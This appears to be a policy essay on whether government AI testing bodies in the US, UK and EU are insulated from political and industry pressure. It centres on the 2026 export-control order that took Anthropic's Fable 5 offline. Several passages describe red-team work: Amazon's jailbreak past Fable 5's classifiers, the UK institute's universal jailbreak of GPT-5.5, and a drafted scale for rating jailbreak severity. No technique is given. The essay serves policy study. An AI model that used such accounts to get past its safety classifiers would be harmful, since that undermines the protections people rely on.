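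It is harder to show that these people used their position to weaken the centre for industry's benefit. Sacks had warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. But the halt to publication, the clearest case of interference, reportedly came from Cairncross, a longtime Republican Party official who wanted model testing to give more weight to security. OpenAI, by contrast, urged officials to preserve the centre's power. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, but AP reported no case in which it had.

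So far, the loss of political insulation has mostly given power to security officials. An internal record of an adviser with AI investments asking the centre to soften a result would be much better evidence of industry influence than his career history. But the halt to publication makes such a request harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the public was told.

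### What would protect a testing body

The four protections most often mentioned are a statute, a fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a duty to publish. Each would have made some of the events of 2025 and 2026 harder to bring about, though an administration could have got around most of these protections.

| Event | Protection that might have prevented it | What the administration could still have done |
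| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming, June 2025 | A statute that sets the centre's name and purpose | Used the new name in public anyway |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | A fixed term with limits on dismissal | Dismissed him and argued that the Constitution allows it |
| Halt to publication, June 2026 | A legal duty to publish results | Classified the results |
| White House reporting line, autumn 2026 | A statute that says whom the director answers to | Made informal requests |

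The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, had the first three. Its director had a five-year term, and its money came from the Federal Reserve rather than a yearly vote in Congress. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 an acting director appointed by Trump told staff to stop nearly all work, and a few months later Congress cut the cap on the bureau's Federal Reserve funding by almost half. The administration couldn't simply abolish the bureau because it was set up by statute, but the statute didn't make the bureau's head use his powers.

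Fixed terms have become the least reliable of the four. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025. A 1914 law allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House didn't accuse her of any of these. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1935, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* the administration asked the Court to overturn that decision and to limit judges' power to reinstate dismissed officials. The Court let Slaughter's removal take effect in September 2025 while it considered the case, and most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president at the December hearing.

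Slaughter's dispute concerns a commission with several members, whereas the US centre has a single director, and *Seila Law* had already made it hard to protect such a director from removal. However, *Seila Law* left some room for limits on removing lower-ranking officers with narrow duties and no power to make policy. An evaluator that only tests models and writes reports might fit that description, but a regulator that can stop a release almost certainly would not. American law may therefore make it easier to protect people who advise on AI than people who can give orders about it, and Congress would be unwise to rely on removal limits for either group.

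A separate budget would keep a minister from underfunding the centre, but the centre would still depend on whoever provided the money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank regulator that sided with Citibank over late fees, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. If three or four developers funded an AI institute in the same way, it would be safer from Congress, but any of them could put pressure on it by threatening to move elsewhere. Congress could avoid this problem by approving a grant for five years at a time.

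A duty to publish is probably the most useful protection for an evaluator, because most of its power comes from publishing. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, can't order the government to do anything. But it must by law publish at least two forecasts a year, and the chancellor can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without waiting for a forecast, and the lack of one added to the alarm in financial markets. Parliament has since allowed the office to publish its own assessment of such plans without being asked.

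A similar law for AI could require the institute to publish its main findings on every model within, say, thirty days of release. For the power-grid model, the institute would report publicly that the model can help an amateur break into a control system, but explain how only in a classified annex. To stop ministers from classifying findings because they are embarrassing, the law could let them withhold a passage only if it would help an attacker, and require them to give the full text to a legislative committee.

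### The bills in Congress

The House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write the US centre and its existing duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million a year. Some lawmakers wanted much more funding, but House rules kept them from going above a ceiling set by another committee. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

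This would protect the centre's existence, which is worthwhile, but Transformer's account of the bill includes neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish. Unless the bill itself contains them, an administration could dismiss a future director, as happened to Burns, or stop the reports again without breaking the new law.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. The centre would also license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its advice.

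Licensing auditors would give the centre something close to regulatory power, which would give a president more reason to want control of its director. Staying inside Commerce could also be a problem, because the department's main mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, State or Defense. A move might reduce commercial influence on the centre, but putting it in Defense would increase the pressure for secrecy.

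The draft would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which hurt its chances. Nobody had introduced it by July, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

The new Congress may be more interested. Democrats will take control in January, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Trahan has already criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. But Trump could veto a bill that limits his control over the centre, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A bill that mainly adds money and a duty to report to Congress is more likely to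 become law than one that protects the director from dismissal.

### The UK and EU arrangements

The UK institute has no statutory basis either. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick, who made his changes to the US institute four months later, needed a legislative vote.

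But British ministers have less power over the staff. By law, the civil service normally recruits on merit through open competition, and a minister can't dismiss an official just because she used to work for a company he dislikes. Both main parties have also supported the institute. A Conservative government created it, and a Labour one gave it more money. This arrangement has worked well so far, but it depends on ministers continuing to want the institute. A chancellor looking for savings could shrink it in one budget, and no law would require it to publish what it had found by then.

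The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act requires the Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the Office, so a new Commission president couldn't drop the task without asking Parliament and the member states to change the law. A panel of scientists, who must by law be independent of AI developers, can also send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which lets people outside the Commission's hierarchy put a risk on record.

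But the Office is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines. The commissioners are political appointees who also handle the EU's trade policy. An evaluator in the Office may think that an American developer deserves a large fine while the commissioners are trying to avoid American tariffs. Her work has a secure legal basis, but the law doesn't ensure that her superiors will act on it.

### Closeness to power and the authority of experts

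Some people think the US centre should move closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that the transfer was planned because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and others told AP that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. The argument is serious because the centre has no power to give orders, so it can matter only if someone with power listens. Its tests had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block two Anthropic models in 2026.

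The UK institute also offers some support for this view. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was its chief technology officer, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. But Downing Street has not, as far as anyone has reported, told the institute to stop publishing, whereas the American arrangement has so far brought more instructions than visible influence.

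Officials whose influence depends on a patron can also lose it when he leaves. In November the White House replaced Cairncross, one of the two men the centre's officials were supposed to report to. His successor, Kirsten Davies, may value their work more than he did or may have other plans.

A deeper objection is that experts shouldn't be able to overrule elected leaders. Voters can't remove an engineer at NIST the way they can remove a president who takes too many risks with AI. Independent officials can also judge badly, as postal officials did when they censored the mail. And an elected government is entitled to choose a director who shares its priorities, even if it gave Burns a poor reason for not being the director.

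The objection is strongest when experts decide how much risk the public should accept. An engineer may be able to estimate how likely an amateur is to get into a power grid's controls with an AI model's help, but she can't determine from her training how many blackouts a country should risk in exchange for a better model. Even the factual part of her work isn't entirely neutral, because choosing what to test involves values.

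A regulator that can stop a release therefore needs a source of authority other than its expertise, usually a law in which elected representatives say what the regulator must protect and what a company has to prove. The regulator gives reasons for its decisions, courts check that it has followed the law, and the legislature can change the law if voters dislike the results. This is the basis for the FDA's power to refuse drugs and for the EU AI Office's powers.

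An evaluator needs much less authority. When it publishes a finding, the president can still ignore it and let the developer release the model, but he can no longer say that nobody warned him. Protecting the right to publish makes it easier for voters to hold him responsible, so the democratic case against powerful experts is weakest here. This also makes the administration's decision to stop the centre's reports harder to defend than its decision to choose another director.

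## What happened when governments and AI developers disagreed

The US centre can't stop a company from releasing a model, but other parts of the American government can. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes the centre, forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for almost three weeks. Politicians and their appointees made the decision, acting on a warning from another technology company.

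### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that would use it for defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

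Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else on 11 June. He mentioned the jailbreak, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models, not just Anthropic's.

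Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. That would mean officials were already looking for faults, whereas they learned of this one by luck if Nolan is right.

On Friday 12 June Bessent met Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and other officials. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, and that the agency saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with Bessent, Cairncross and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He argued that they had misunderstood the problem, because this jailbreak was much narrower than one that would bypass all of the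 model's safeguards.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of those calls. A senior official said the White House had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Someone familiar with the company's position said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). A source close to the company denied any refusal in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

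Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. American rules also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone. When Amodei realised this and rang Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The same official said Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction.

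Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. They met officials on 15 June but did not discuss lifting the controls, according to The Standard's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration*. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. There were around 100 of them, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

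The government overrode Anthropic's objections and kept the order in place for 18 days. The order ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards and accepted conditions, agreeing to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to DW.

### How serious the fault was

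An override can remain in force even if it was based on a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the tasks from Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too.

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this result, but cybersecurity leaders wrote to the government to make the same point and ask it to reverse the measures, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. They also worried that the measures would take a good defensive tool away from the people who protect networks.

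The administration's best reply is that it had to decide before anyone had made these comparisons. The model underneath Fable 5's safeguards was far more dangerous than those in the older systems, so a small gap in its safeguards might have led to a larger one. Anthropic says this did not happen, and the public evidence favours the company. The only source for the NSA's contrary judgement is an unnamed official.

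Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The June jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

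The scale is sensible, and having one would have helped officials in June. But if the government adopts it unchanged, officials will be judging developers by a standard the developers wrote. The hypothetical agency had the same problem when its director borrowed a trade association's list of serious faults.

### Who made the decision in Washington

The goal came from the president and a few of his senior appointees. Bessent had worried since the spring that hackers with a model like Mythos could attack the financial system, and Axios reported that Wiles was receptive. The case resembles the raw-materials disputes Krasner studied, in which American leaders were most willing to disappoint companies when they thought national security was at stake. It looks much less like the cases Skocpol describes, in which career officials bring their own plan.

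The dispute also wasn't simply between government and industry, because the warning came from Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world. Amazon owned a stake in Anthropic and stood to lose money from the order, so it was unlikely to be plotting against a competitor. Still, the officials learned of the fault from a company that sells AI models itself.

Hostility to Anthropic may have contributed to the June order. Sacks said the order had nothing to do with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, though the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated having cut ties with Anthropic. If the dispute made officials more willing to act, the order is weaker evidence of what they would do to a developer they liked.

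The US centre's role is the hardest to establish. Transformer writes that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But other people who had influence with the president made the decision, and the tests apparently had little effect on it. The US official who spoke to Axios said the centre played a larger role later. By that account, Anthropic came to Washington to prove that it had already solved the problem, but the centre and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, and the company had to make more.

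These accounts are consistent if the centre had little say in whether to block the models but more in when to release them. The claim about release timing depends on one unnamed official, who had a reason to make the process sound technical. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that the centre's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The two claims may both be true, since testers can think a system is strong overall and still want one weakness fixed. The centre's own assessment would help settle the question, but the administration had told the centre to stop publishing.

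Suppose a minister has blocked the power-grid model for reasons of her own. The developer repairs it, and she asks the forty engineers whether the repair works. The developer must now satisfy the engineers to get the model unblocked, so they have a power that no law gave them and that they will lose when the minister loses interest.

### What outlasted the order

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These promises should improve testing, but they also make the testers more dependent on a company they test, since an underfunded centre may come to need Anthropic's computing power.

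The centre gained little standing from the affair. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the programme's named participants did not include the centre.

The dispute produced no law either. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It objected that this order followed no such process. In September, three months after the order, Amodei again called for regulation, and Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

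### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a new model while Anthropic's were offline. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a US official had suggested other developers were unlikely to face similar restrictions. But on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

At first only about 20 partners could use the model, and the government approved each by name. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The company had dealt with Cairncross's office, the White House science office and Lutnick. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it kept good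 tools from people who needed them.

This delay doesn't count as an override, because OpenAI agreed to it. Trump's executive order of 2 June had only set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners (CNA, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*). But two weeks earlier, the same officials had taken a competitor's product off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a dispute with the government.

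CEPA (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight. It must have felt that way to OpenAI, but the claim overstates the legal change, since the executive order still did not oblige developers to submit their models.

The Commerce Department had cleared the wide release by 8 July. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department did so after the centre ran additional tests, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the centre's questions. The centre's role seems bigger here than in the blocking of Anthropic's models, but Transformer calls the centre peripheral to this decision too.

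Tests that come before an approval may not have caused it. In his memo, Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview, and OpenAI got one about twelve days after announcing the preview. The evidence of the centre's influence would be much stronger if a test had led OpenAI to change the model or had delayed the release.

The centre may also have found nothing that justified a longer wait. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 rates the models "High" for cyber capability, one level below the company's top category. The two stronger versions could find vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack, but in tests they couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. The rating is OpenAI's own, but officials who agreed with it would have had no reason to hold the model back.

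The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, and there are several possible reasons. OpenAI had no feud with the Pentagon. Its model wasn't yet on sale, so a delay didn't take anything away from existing customers. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic when it argued. Early disclosure is a weaker explanation, because both companies had shown officials their plans and their models' abilities before launch, and Anthropic had worked with government testers on Fable 5's safeguards.

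### Fixes that followed the UK institute's tests

Developers do change their products after the UK institute tests them, even though it has neither export controls nor a president willing to use them for its purposes. The institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single method that worked across a class of forbidden requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the method got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber question in the test, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

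OpenAI had supplied those questions to the outside attackers, presumably because it wanted to know where its safeguards would fail. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of a jailbreak government testers found, instead of patching the single fault. Also that year, the US centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

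These improvements are real, but governments didn't override the developers to get them. The developers asked for the tests, wanted the vulnerabilities fixed and publicly took credit for the fixes. The accounts of what changed also come mostly from the companies, which are less likely to publicize a fault they decided not to fix.

In other cases the institute did its work before a release, or soon after an announcement, without visibly changing the decision. Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to that model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The findings were useful and security experts cited them widely, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model. The institute may have shared results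 privately before then.

Fable 5 is a more awkward example. The institute was one of several bodies that helped attack the model's safeguards before launch, in testing that Anthropic says took thousands of hours in total. Anthropic listed vulnerabilities that the institute had found, and it released the model. Three days later, the US government blocked it because of a report from Amazon. Either the British testers had missed something important, or they had judged such faults tolerable and the US government disagreed. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models makes the second explanation more likely.

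The American order covered every foreign national, so, read literally, it also barred British testers from both models. The institute's access therefore depends on the US government as well as the developers.

Sometimes the institute's results give nobody a reason to delay. The institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on an industrial control system, similar to the invented power-grid test. GPT-5.5 didn't complete the attack, and neither had any other model. The institute cautioned that its simulations lack some defences that real networks have, such as people actively trying to stop the attacker, so even a success would not have proved that the model could do the same on a real network.

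Neither The New York Times nor Transformer describes a case in which the institute wanted a fault fixed before release and the developer wanted to ship without fixing it. Such a case would be a proper test of the institute's power. These disputes may happen in private, or the institute's scientists and the developers' safety teams, who share much of their training, may rarely disagree that strongly.

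### The EU AI Office's first requests

The EU AI Office could take such a dispute further. It sent its first requests for information in August, soon after its enforcement powers took effect. A request shows that the Office is willing to use those powers, but it is not a decision about the model.

A company's reply is also hard to interpret, because answering a compulsory question isn't evidence of goodwill. The AI Act protects trade secrets, so outsiders may learn little about what a developer said or how long it argued before answering.

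Suppose the Office asks the developer of the power-grid model for its internal test records. The records are sparse, so the Office's engineers examine the model themselves and conclude that the risk is serious. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. That would be an override if the developer objected and the requirement survived any appeal to the EU's courts.

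A negotiated settlement is more likely. Before imposing anything, the Office can open talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. A company facing a large fine might offer to fix the fault in exchange for closing the case. The fix would be recorded as voluntary even if the company had fought it for six months, so anyone who counted only formal orders would miss the Office's influence.

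This procedure gives developers much of what Anthropic said it lacked in June, including written reasons and a chance to respond. It is also slow. Washington went from Jassy's warning to a global shutdown in about a day, while the Office could need months to reach the same point. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

### Comparing the cases

The table below scores the officials who made the decision in each case, or the testers if no one above them made a decision. In the American cases, these officials were mostly political appointees. Neither Bessent, who had run a hedge fund, nor Lutnick, who had run a brokerage, came from a frontier developer, but Sacks, a technology investor, was among the people who influenced the outcome, according to Transformer. "Shared beliefs" means a common technical view of what a developer should have to prove.

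| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | UK safeguard tests | EU information requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulation from industry | Mixed | Mixed | Low among the scientific leaders | High for the first director, unclear for the evaluators |
| Shared beliefs | Weak among the deciders | Weak among the deciders | Strong | Unclear |
| Legal power | Strong, through export controls | Indirect, through the example of Anthropic | None | Strong |
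| Information | Thin at first, better after government tests | Fairly good | Good on behaviour, poor on training | A right to demand it, but few people to check it |
| Political backing | Strong, from the president | Strong | Steady, but no known dispute to test it | No known dispute to test it |
| Crisis | A sudden alarm | The same alarm, two weeks later | None | None |
| Result | Override for 18 days, then conditions | A short delay by agreement | Fixes that developers wanted | Requests, which are not an override |

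The only override happened when strong legal power, presidential backing and a sudden alarm were all present. Any one of them might have been enough, or the order might have needed all three. The table's four cases are too few to tell which conditions mattered, since six conditions can combine in 64 ways even if each is only present or absent.

GPT-5.6 looks like the best comparison with Anthropic's models, since the officials, the centre and the month were mostly the same. But the cases aren't independent. OpenAI knew about the order against Anthropic when it agreed to wait, so the first case helped cause the result of the second.

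The British and American cases differ on almost every row. The UK institute has scientists who share a technical outlook, but it has no power to give orders. The American officials who blocked Fable 5 had that power but did not share a technical outlook. Either difference could explain the different results, as could the fact that the British testers were mostly helping companies do what those companies already wanted to do.

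Another problem is that the cases include only disagreements that became public. There may be no public record when a tester persuades a developer to wait a month, or decides not to complain because the institute would lose its access. The scores are also debatable. Someone who trusts the NSA's reading of Amazon's report would rate the government's information in June much higher than someone who trusts Anthropic's reading.

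In the Fable 5 case, a government overrode a frontier developer without a united group of technical officials setting the goal. This single case is evidence against the claim that such a group is always necessary, but it can't show whether one would have chosen a better goal.

A case in which officials had legal power but there was no crisis would be more informative. For example, the EU AI Office might order a change to an American model when there was no AI scare in the news, and the developer might refuse. If the order survived, that would suggest legal power is enough without a crisis. If the commissioners dropped it during trade talks with Washington, political backing would seem to matter more.
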